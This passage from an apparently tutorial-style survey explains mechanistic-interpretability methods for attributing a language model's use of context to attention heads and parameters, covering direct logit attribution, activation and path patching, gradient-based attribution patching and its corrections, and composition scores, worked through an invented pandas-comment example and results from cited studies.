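| Component | No comment | Unrelated comment | Relevant comment | Relevant minus none | Relevant minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Head B | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
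| Head C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Head D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit difference | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Head A responds to the relevant comment. Its contribution hardly changes when the experimenter adds the unrelated comment but rises to 1.6 with the relevant one, so A accounts for 1.5 of the 2.7 that comes from the comment's content. Head C responds to any comment. Its contribution is 0.4 higher with either comment than with none, so a deletion test would attribute 0.4 to it even though it is not context-responsive. This increase accounts for half of the 0.8 by which the unrelated comment raised the logit difference.

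Head B favours `df` in all three prompts, as a head that copies `df` from the argument list would. Both comments weaken this preference, perhaps by taking some of the head's attention, and the relevant comment weakens it slightly more. The 0.2 difference between their effects is too small to interpret with only one control, because a second unrelated comment could easily shift B by as much.

Head D makes no direct contribution in any prompt, but it could be either irrelevant or essential. It might work at the end of the comment, combining `removed` and `append` into a vector that A later reads. The logits at the equals sign depend directly only on what components write there, so a head that writes only at other positions has a direct contribution of exactly zero. Finding such a role requires altering D and recomputing everything after it, which measures its total effect.

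Similarly, some of the 1.0 from everything else may come from MLPs that respond to what A wrote, in which case A contributes more than the 1.5 attributed to it.

### Heads that use text without copying it

A head's direct contribution can be divided further, because its output is a sum over the positions it reads. The share from position $j$ is

$$c_{h,j} = A_{ij} \, (u \cdot W_O W_V x_j)$$

where $u$ is the answer direction, with the normalisation included. Suppose that 1.3 of head A's 1.6 comes from the comment's tokens and 0.3 from the rest of the prompt. Then A reads the comment and writes something that favours `pd`, although `pd` isn't there. If most of the 1.6 came from `pd` in the import line instead, A would be a copying head, and the comment would have made it read that line more. (The division is by position, so it doesn't show where the information first came from. Earlier layers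 may have moved it there.)

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, turned this division into a way of searching for heads. Their example is a head that attends to the words "Eiffel Tower" and writes towards the name "Yuki". Their score, abbreviated LOCOS, compares the contribution from the relevant text with that from an equally long stretch of the remaining prompt:

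$$\text{LOCOS}(h) = \sum_{j \in S} c_{h,j} - \frac{|S|}{N - |S|} \sum_{j \notin S} c_{h,j}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. For head A, with ten of 40 tokens in the comment, the score is 1.3 − (10/30) × 0.3 = 1.2. The researchers average the score over all answer tokens in the trials that the model gets right. To simplify the contribution, they use only the logit of the correct token, so a head that raised `pd` and `df` equally would still score. They also leave out the final normalisation, arguing that it rescales all heads by nearly the same amount at any one token and so doesn't change their order. That amount may still differ between prompts.

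LOCOS compares positions within one prompt, so finding context-responsive heads with it takes a further step. If head C's score of 0.5 comes entirely from the comment's tokens and would be the same for any comment, subtracting each head's score on the control prompt would bring C to zero and leave A far ahead.

Gema and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families with NoLiMa, a needle test in which the model has to understand the inserted sentence instead of matching its words. The copying score fails here. The best head's average fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. To check the heads that LOCOS found, the researchers replaced their queries with an average one, which makes a head attend almost evenly to everything. They measured the answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. Disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B in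 this way had these effects:

| How the 50 heads were chosen | Answer overlap (0.401 with all heads intact) |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of contributions | 0.148 |
| Copying score, ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Copying score, NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the LOCOS heads left recall of memorised facts and performance on simple arithmetic close to normal, so the damage was not general. But disabling these heads also hurt ordinary copying in five of the six models, so they are not specific to indirect answers.

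The second row of the table is the most useful comparison because it keeps the same contrast between positions and removes only the information about what heads write. That information clearly helped in three models, made little difference in two, and made the selection worse in Gemma-3-27B. With 20 heads disabled in that model, the overlap was 0.369 for LOCOS and 0.118 for attention alone. The researchers do not have a full explanation for this. Knowing what a head writes usually improves the choice of heads, but the attention version is worth calculating too.

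One objection is that the test is circular. LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct token's logit, so disabling them would lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. In reply, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores and found almost no damage. They describe these heads as raising the answer's logit based on text outside the needle. But a head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, and disabling it should do no harm. The result would be more convincing if they had separated the two kinds of head.

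Like the score that missed head D, this method measures only a head's direct effect. It therefore favours heads in late layers, which have fewer components after them and so act more directly. In the Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads were all in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that estimates how later layers will transform a vector. Late layers still dominated, but the results now included two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed. A linear map cannot account for a head whose output becomes useful only after an MLP has processed it. When the researchers patched activations to measure total effects, only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten.

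### Comparing what a head's output would predict

The scores above need an answer direction or a target token. ARC-JSD, the method by which Li and colleagues rank heads, instead compares the whole distribution over next tokens that a head's output implies. It first removes each sentence of the context in turn to find the one whose absence changes the model's predictions most. It then decodes each head's output as if it were the final vector, a technique called the logit lens, with that sentence present and again without it:

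$$P_h = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \sigma(h_i)), \qquad \text{score}(h) = \sum_{t} \text{JSD}\big(P_h^{\text{with}}(t),\, P_h^{\text{without}}(t)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the final matrix, $\sigma$ is the final normalisation and $t$ runs over the tokens of the answer.

The formula has a serious weakness because it normalises each head's output separately. This makes all the vectors the same size, so the score ignores how strongly each head wrote. Suppose head A writes in the same direction with both comments, but 16 times as strongly with the relevant one, which would match its contributions of 0.1 and 1.6. Its decoded distribution would be the same both times, so its score would be zero. A head with a tiny output could get a high score if the direction of that output changed, even though it has almost no effect on the final logits. Dividing every head's output by the $r$ of the whole residual stream,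 as in direct logit attribution, would avoid both errors.

Li and colleagues report several checks, with mixed results. Masking the ten heads with the highest scores changed the model's predictions by an average of 2.23 in summed divergence, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result varied by 0.76, so the difference is within that variation. When they disabled heads one at a time in Qwen2-1.5B, those with higher scores tended to matter more for identifying the right sentence.

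Their most practical test used Qwen2-7B and 200 questions. They weakened the top five heads and MLPs whenever these seemed to move the prediction away from the answer. The share of answers that contradicted the context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they weakened random components. However, they decided when to weaken a component using a second measure, which compares the model's best guess before and after each layer with the token it finally wrote. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the head scores alone.

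## Scoring a head by intervening on it, and by gradient estimates

Head D made no direct contribution to the choice between `pd` and `df`, so only an intervention can show whether it matters. Measuring total effects takes a forward pass for each change to a head, so covering thousands of heads at many positions takes a lot of compute. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first, then intervene only on the heads that look important. Apart from one small test on Python docstrings, all the experiments below used ordinary text.

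### Three kinds of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output with something that carries no information about the comment. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, here the prompt with the unrelated comment.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give a head different scores. Head C adds 0.5 to the logit difference with either comment. Setting its output to zero therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.5, while resampling from the control prompt changes nothing, because C contributes the same amount there. If C averages 0.2 over ordinary code, mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.3. Head B's scores differ even in sign. It contributes −0.7 with the relevant comment and −0.9 with the unrelated one, so zero ablation raises the logit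 difference by 0.7 and resampling lowers it by 0.2. (These figures count direct contributions only.) Resampling isolates the effect of the comment's content. The other two methods also remove whatever else the head does for the completion, such as keeping the syntax right.

Zero ablation can also change the model's answer even if the head carries no useful information. A head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers have learned to work with it. Removing that vector gives those layers an input unlike anything in training. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation. They consider replacing the activation with its mean slightly more principled, but in most situations they recommend using values from a second prompt.

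### Patching in both directions

Resample ablation is one direction of activation patching, called noising. The experimenter copies a component's value from the control run into the run with the relevant comment and checks whether the preference for `pd` weakens, which tests whether the component's original value is necessary to keep the answer. Denoising copies a value from the relevant run into the control run and checks whether the preference for `pd` appears, which tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer.

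Noising and denoising can find different heads. Suppose D combines `removed` with `append`, and a different earlier head supplies each. Noising either head spoils D's output, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them in the control run has no effect, because the other still has its control value. If instead the two heads can substitute for each other, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either restores the answer.

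A positive result from denoising is also easy to overinterpret. Head A's output in the relevant run already contains the result of D's computation, so copying that output into the control run can restore the answer even while D keeps its control value. The experiment shows that the information reached A, but not that A computed it.

In the pandas example, the direct contributions suggested that A accounts for 1.5 of the comment's effect, so noising A should lower the logit difference from 1.5 to zero. Suppose that it falls only to 0.7. The reason is another head, E, in a later layer than A. E was part of "everything else" in the earlier table. These are the (invented) results for both directions:

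| Component patched | Control value put into the relevant run (starts at 1.5) | Relevant value put into the control run (starts at −1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Head E | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Heads A and E together | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Head D | −0.3 | 0.6 |

E normally adds 0.3 in response to the relevant comment. When A's contribution is removed, E's rises to 1.0, which makes up for 0.7 of the 1.5 lost from A. E is a backup head, meaning it does little until another head's contribution is removed. Noising alone makes A look about half as important as it is, and E almost irrelevant.

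Patching D lowers the logit difference to −0.3 because D marks the comment for both A and E. Without the mark, E has nothing to read and can't compensate. So D has the largest total effect, 1.8 of the 2.7 that comes from the comment's content, even though it makes no direct contribution. A gets its full 1.5 in the denoising column because the control run has no mark from D, so E adds nothing there whatever A does.

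Backup heads occur in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how, on the sentences about John and Mary, ablating a name-copying head in GPT-2 small causes another head to take over. They also cite a study in which this compensation restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. The remaining 0.3 is usually still visible, but for a weaker head it could easily fall below an experimenter's threshold. Patching suspected groups of heads together, as in the third row of the table, addresses this problem.

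### Path patching

A and E patched together give the same result as D, which suggests that D works through these two heads. But equal numbers could be a coincidence. Path patching tests the connection itself, by letting a change in one component reach only one other. For the path from D to A, the steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every component.
2. Run the relevant prompt again with D's output replaced by its control value. Hold every component between D and A at its saved value from the relevant run, so that the change can reach A only directly. Record what A now writes.
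3. Run the relevant prompt a third time with D back to normal. Insert the output recorded for A, let everything after A recompute, and measure the logit difference.

In the example, patching the path from D to A gives 0.7, and patching the path from D to E gives 1.2. These are losses of 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, but patching both paths at once causes a loss of 1.8. The difference of 0.7 is E's compensation, which can only happen while E still receives the mark.

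If the receiver is the final logits, every other component keeps its saved value, and the result is the sender's direct effect, which is zero for D. The receiver can also be a single input to a head. Changing only A's key or query input shows whether D affects where A attends, and changing only its value input shows whether D affects what A reads there.

### Answering from a passage or from memory

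Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used direct-effect patching to compare how a model answers a question from a passage in the prompt with how it answers from memory. This is similar to the difference between a code model following a comment and falling back on its default behavior. They worked mainly with Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, which are all old models now.

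Another model wrote the passages for their 1,000 factual questions. In the context condition, they replaced the answer in the passage with a similar one, so the Space Needle was in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answered "New York" must have used the passage. In the memory condition, they replaced the answer with something unusable, such as a dash, and the model answered "Seattle" from memory.

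For the patching, they made corrupted prompts with a different subject in the question and a different subject and answer in the passage. They copied each component's output at the last position from the corrupted run into the normal run, and held all other components at their normal values. A component's score was one minus the probability the model still assigned to the original answer. They then patched the highest-scoring components together, and added more until the average score passed a threshold.

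The circuits for answering from the passage and answering from memory had little overlap. About 10 heads were enough to score above 0.95 when the model answered from the passage, but more than 30 were needed for a relatively high score when it answered from memory. MLPs mattered more for answers from memory in all three models. For answers from the passage, they hardly mattered in Vicuna and Phi-3, but in Llama-3-8B the last-layer MLP alone scored 0.9.

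Basu and colleagues tested the context circuit by replacing it with a random one, which gave the answer a probability of only 0.045 to 0.081. Ablating the context circuit reduced accuracy on three public question-answering datasets more than ablating a random circuit did. They also tried to switch the model from answering from memory to using the passage. Increasing attention to the passage's answer in the top attention layers of the context circuit made the model give that answer to 92% of the memory questions. Mean-ablating the top MLPs of the memory circuit had the same effect on 68%.

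The switching test shows that these attention layers can carry an answer from the passage when forced to attend to it, but it is weaker evidence about what they normally do. One head in the context circuit attended sharply to the answer in the passage even when the model answered from memory. Scoring heads by attention would therefore have credited this one with using the passage when the passage didn't determine the answer. Basu and colleagues could still use the head to pick out the relevant sentence, and adding that sentence to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 9%.

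The design limits how much of this applies to a real conflict. The memory condition uses a dash instead of a rival answer, so it resembles a useless comment more than one that contradicts what the model has learned. The corrupted prompts also changed the subject of the question, so some of the heads found may handle the subject instead of the passage. Because the score counts any loss of the original answer, it does not distinguish a change of answer from general damage. The main results cover only direct effects at the last position, so a head like D would not appear in them.

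### Tracking a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used path patching in several stages to trace further back from the output. In their prompts, a rabbit starts in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what is in Box R. The sentence about the swap is context that changes the answer from "rabbit" to "sock", much as a line that swaps two variables does in code, although the study used only English text.

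The model could update its record of both boxes as soon as it processes the swap, or keep the original record and apply the swap only at the question. Oh and Demberg first copied residual stream vectors between prompts that differed in one box or object. Information about the object went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes went through the later sentences. Patching at the end had a stronger effect than patching just after the swap, which favours the second explanation.

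They then used 100 prompts to search for the heads involved, working backwards from the output. The corrupted prompts assigned the objects to the boxes at random. They first took the 50 heads whose direct path to the output mattered most for the correct answer, and then the 50 that most affected the queries of those heads. They added 25, 10 and 10 heads in three more stages. Finally, they removed the heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy.

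In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads remained. With all other heads mean-ablated, the model still ranked the correct object first in 89% of 300 new examples, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The results for all four models were:

| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: circuit | Accuracy: random heads | Logit margin: full model | Logit margin: circuit |
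|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 8.87 | 2.76 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 17.83 | 14.10 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 4.72 | 3.70 |

The 38 heads in the first circuit recover most of the accuracy but less than a third of the logit margin. The correct object's average lead over the others fell from 8.87 to 2.76. In Llama3.2-3B the margin rose, presumably because the ablation also removed heads that reduced it. The ablation left the MLPs in place, so these results don't show that the 38 heads do the task by themselves.

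Oh and Demberg also tested a group of heads they called dereferencers by copying only these heads' attention weights from another prompt. When the other prompt required reading from the first box, the logit of "rabbit", which was in that box in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. When the other prompt differed only in its objects, the logit of the new object rose by 0.26. So these heads determine which box the model reads from, and do not carry the object.

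A further test located this choice in the queries and keys. Shifting the dereferencers' queries from one box's average towards another's switched the position they attended to most in 47% of examples, compared with 6% for a random shift of the same size. Shifting the keys along with the queries mostly cancelled the effect. The two Llama models relied mainly on the keys.

The search noised heads one path at a time, which makes a backup head like E look unimportant. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their circuits may omit redundant or backup components, which might explain part of the lost margin. The prompts were also very uniform, with single-token objects and, in most tests, only one swap.

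### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Patching every head at every position is slow. For GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and a prompt of 100 tokens, it takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces them with an estimate. Let $L(a)$ be the logit difference in the relevant run, as a function of one head's output $a$, and let $a'$ be the head's output in the control run. Noising the head changes the logit difference by $L(a') - L(a)$. The first term of a Taylor series approximates this as

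$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \, \nabla_a L(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a L(a)$ gives the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in the head's output. Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The three passes take about as much compute as four forward passes, so Nanda estimates a speedup of roughly 30,000 times in the GPT-2 XL case.

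Unlike a direct contribution, the gradient includes effects that pass through later layers, but it measures only the effect of very small changes. If E's output hardly changes when A is slightly weakened, and E takes over only when A's signal is gone, the estimate for A will be close to −1.5, while actual patching gives −0.8. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of the model, such as the output of a single head, and poor for whole residual stream vectors. He recommends using it to find candidates and then patching them to check.

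The approximation fails badly when attention is saturated. If only one token's key changes, a head's attention weight on that token is a sigmoid of the token's score relative to the others:

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose head A gives the comment a relative score of 4.6 when D has marked it, and a score 6 lower when D hasn't. The attention weight then falls from 0.99 to 0.20, a drop of 0.79. The slope of the sigmoid at 4.6 is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0099, so the gradient estimate of the drop is only 6 × 0.0099 = 0.06. The more strongly a head attends to the comment, the flatter the curve, and the less the gradient attributes to whatever directed the head there. Taking the gradient at the control run instead would overestimate the change, at 0.95.

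*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found many such misses among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, a text model. Its correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after a change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. In the example, it would correctly give a drop of 0.79 for the change in the key. But the method could still miss D, because the correction applies to the queries and keys themselves, and the ordinary estimate for D's output still passes through the flat part of A's sigmoid.

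Kramár and colleagues describe a second kind of miss, which can occur when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers have opposite signs. If these effects are +2.0 and −1.6, the true total is 0.4, but overestimating the size of the second by 25% gives an estimate of zero. To break up this accidental cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

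Even with these corrections, they check the estimates by actually patching the components with the largest ones, which removes false positives. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any effect they missed. The uncorrected method already outperformed the other shortcuts they tried.

### From scored edges to a circuit

A circuit also needs connections, and there are many more of those than heads. GPT-2 small has 32,491 when each head and MLP counts as one component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply the same estimate to each connection, or edge. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

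$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the relevant and control runs, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. They average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute value, and keep the top $k$.

Syed and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with ones that people had worked out by hand for three tasks. Their method matched the handmade circuits better overall than ACDC, an automated method that actually patches the edges, although ACDC did better on one task. This is surprising because the estimated scores were inaccurate. On a task of completing Python docstrings with a small model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and were typically about double the real size. A method can evidently rank edges roughly correctly even when its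 individual scores are poor. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the handmade circuits are an imperfect standard.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the flat-gradient problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the relevant and control prompts, the score becomes

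$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

They use $m = 5$, which takes about five times as many gradient calculations but still scores all edges at once. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at five equally spaced scores from −0.2 to 4.6 predicts a drop of 0.69, much closer to the actual 0.79 than the single-slope estimate of 0.06. The blended inputs don't correspond to any real text. Halfway between the pandas comment and its control, each token's vector is a mixture of the vectors for two unrelated tokens. Because the tokens are blended in pairs, the two comments must have the same number of tokens.

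Integrated gradients also make KL divergence usable as the output measure. The relevant run's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and the simple method scores every edge as zero. Integrated gradients avoid this by using blended inputs, where the gradient is not zero.

Picking the highest scores doesn't by itself produce a connected circuit. Suppose the ranking for the pandas example is as follows, with F and G two further heads:

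| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| A → logits | 1.5 |
| D → A | 1.4 |
| Comment tokens → D | 1.2 |
| F → G | 0.6 |
| E → logits | 0.3 |
| D → E | 0.3 |

The top four edges include F → G, but none of the four continues from G towards the logits. Pruning removes this dead end and leaves a chain from the comment through D and A to the logits. A greedy search avoids the dead end by starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. The fourth edge it adds is E → logits, and the fifth is D → E. With a limit of four edges, the backup route would lack D → E, and pruning would remove it.

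Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits, meaning ones that preserve more of the model's behaviour when only the circuit operates normally. They rank edges by absolute score because keeping only edges that help the answer would improve the circuit's performance but leave out components that work against the answer, such as head B. On six simple text tasks in GPT-2 small, integrated gradients produced circuits at least as faithful as the simple estimate, though circuits from real patching scores were still better in some cases.

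### Predicting when the estimate is wrong

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines where the errors of the simple estimate come from. The next term of the Taylor series makes this precise:

$$L(a + \delta) - L(a) = \delta^\top \nabla_a L + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $\delta = a' - a$ is the change in the component's output, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$, which describe how the gradient changes. The term with $H$ is usually the largest part of the error. It comes mainly from how later layers respond to the change, not from the shape of the function at the component. In three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The estimate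 for D has the same problem, because of a nonlinearity in A.

Computing all of $H$ would be impractical, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. The size of the second term relative to the first also serves as a warning:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta^\top \nabla_a L|}$$

A small $R$ means the simple estimate is probably accurate. Zhang and Wang suggest checking components with $R$ above about 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In the sigmoid example, $R$ is 2.9, well above the threshold.

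Adding the second term helps only if $\delta$ is small enough. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and apply the correction at each. The methods give these results for the sigmoid:

| Method | Predicted drop in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Actual change | 0.79 |
| Gradient alone | 0.06 |
| One second-order correction | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.69 |
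| Second-order correction in five steps | 0.82 |

On real models, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task is the one about John and Mary, and the facts task requires factual knowledge.

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
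| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. With Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, and five steps reduced it to slightly below its original value. On the facts task, the error stayed above 40% with every method for both models in the table, and the lowest error for another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was 32%. For that task, the experimenters replaced one token with a random one, which can cause a large change. Errors could also be large when a whole comment is compared with its control, because the two differ in several tokens, a case that Zhang and Wang leave to future work.

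Integrated gradients gave nearly the same accuracy as five steps. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on the 8B model because they estimated it would take 25 GPU-days per task. Their estimate is for a version that treats each head separately, whereas the version by Hanna and colleagues scores everything at once.

For example, real patching ranks one GPT-2 head seventh on the names task, but the simple estimate makes its effect 4.4 times too small and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of 20 heads would have left it out. The head's $R$ of 1.32 correctly triggers the warning, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

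### Heads that could use context in translation

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) takes gradients of the attention weights instead of a head's output. In the main task, the correct translation of a word depends on an earlier sentence. For example, the German or French pronoun for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. The four models studied have 1 to 9 billion parameters and translate from English into German, French, Polish and Russian.

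Their real intervention sets a head's attention from one word to another, for example from the pronoun to its noun, to 0.99. It then measures whether the model more often prefers the correct translation to versions with one word changed. Testing every combination of head and word pair takes thousands of evaluations, so they rank the combinations first by the gradient of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \mu - p(\text{correct}) + \max_i p(\text{wrong}_i)\big)$$

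When the margin $\mu$ is zero, only examples the model gets wrong count. The researchers average the gradients over the dataset and apply the real intervention to only the top 3% of combinations, which saves more than 96% of the computation.

They checked the ranking by applying the real intervention to every combination, except in the largest model, where they tested only five of the relations between words because testing them all would have taken too much compute. Average precision, which would be 1 if all the combinations that improved accuracy came first, was between 0.45 and 0.68. With a standard loss that uses only the correct word's probability, it was below 0.04 in six of seven tests. The loss therefore had to compare the correct word with the alternatives, as the logit difference does. Even in the tests where another loss did better, this ranking placed all the useful combinations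 in its top 1%.

Gradients for individual examples were much less reliable. As the researchers varied a head's attention from 0.01 to 0.99, the gradient for a single example sometimes changed sign, while the average over the dataset changed steadily. A gradient score for a single prompt, such as the one with the pandas comment, therefore needs to be confirmed with a real intervention.

The researchers compared intervening on a head with training it to attend to the relevant word, for four combinations in the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM. The best intervention raised accuracy on German pronouns by 3.58 points, from 83.14%, but training that head's query and key parameters raised it by only 1.00 point. For another head, training raised accuracy by 2.72 points and the intervention by 2.84.

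These scores measure whether more attention would help, not whether the head carries the context now. Some heads in the same model already attended strongly to the relevant word, but neither raising nor lowering that attention changed accuracy significantly. Maka and colleagues suspect that these heads are redundant because other heads do the same job. They did not test this by ablating the suspected heads together, so the heads may instead have no role in choosing the word.

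## Attributing behaviour to learned parameters

The pandas comment changes a code model's activations but not its parameters, so it is unclear how a parameter could account for any of the comment's effect. Activation patching has no equivalent for parameters, because the two runs have the same parameters and copying them from one to the other changes nothing. Scoring parameters therefore requires a different comparison.

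### A fixed parameter with a changing score

Take a single parameter $w$ that multiplies an input $x$ to give $y = wx$. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the gradient times the parameter is

$$w \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial w} = wx$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.5, and $x$ is 0.2 with the unrelated comment and 3 with the relevant one. The score rises from 0.1 to 1.5, although $w$ does not change. The score measures how much the model uses the parameter on a given prompt, so a difference in score between two prompts is a difference in use. If we instead divide the change in $y$ among the quantities that changed, the full 1.4 is attributed to $x$ and none to $w$. Both results are correct, but only the score gives information about parameters.

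In a full model, the same parameter multiplies an input at every position $t$, and later layers process the results. With $L$ as the logit difference, the score becomes

$$w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_t w \, x_t \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

The score can now change even if the parameter's inputs don't, because later layers may respond differently to its output. Each token of a comment also adds a term to the sum, which is another reason to use a control of equal length. Terms from different positions can cancel, so a parameter that adds 1 at `removed` and subtracts 1 at the equals sign scores zero even though the model uses it at both positions.

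The score estimates how much $L$ would fall if $w$ were zero. It uses the same linear approximation as attribution patching, with zero in place of the control value. It also fails in the same way when attention is saturated, so the parameters that direct head A to the comment could score close to zero.

### Connections read from the matrices

Researchers can also look for possible connections between heads without running the model. Each head writes to the residual stream in certain directions and reads from it in certain directions, and its parameters determine both. If $W_1$ is the matrix an earlier head writes with and $W_2$ the matrix a later head reads with, the composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

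$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If D wrote in only one direction and A read in only that direction, the score would be 1. If the two directions were perpendicular, it would be 0.

Real heads write and read in many directions at once, which makes the score noisy. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier work had shown that certain "inhibition" heads stop the name-copying heads from attending to "John", but the scores for these known connections were not reliably higher than those for random heads.

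The signal became much clearer when they split each head's matrix into simpler ones with the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i s_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term reads along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along one direction, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. In one inhibition head, a single term's score with a name-copying head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms.

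Merullo and colleagues then set individual terms to zero in the model's parameters. Removing the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head generally reduced the copying head's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 7% to 14%, although editing one of the four heads on its own had little effect. The method worked for connections that affect a later head's queries or values, but not for those that affect its keys. The test also started from a circuit that other researchers had found by running the model, so it is better evidence that the score can confirm known connections than that it can find new ones.

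A high score means only that the later head could read what the earlier one writes. On a particular prompt, D might attend to the first token and write almost nothing that A can use. The score is also the same for every prompt, so it can't show which connections respond to the comment.

### Interference weights

Some connections are large and yet do nothing useful on any prompt. A model represents many more things than its residual stream has dimensions, so it can't set the connection between every pair of them independently. Training makes some connections strong because they help, and others become strong as a side effect. Researchers call the useless or harmful ones interference weights. (They are products of learned parameters, not attention weights.)

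Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, demonstrated interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a trained approximation whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the matrices to get every direct connection the architecture allows between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

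The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse.

To find such cases, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove a connection, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

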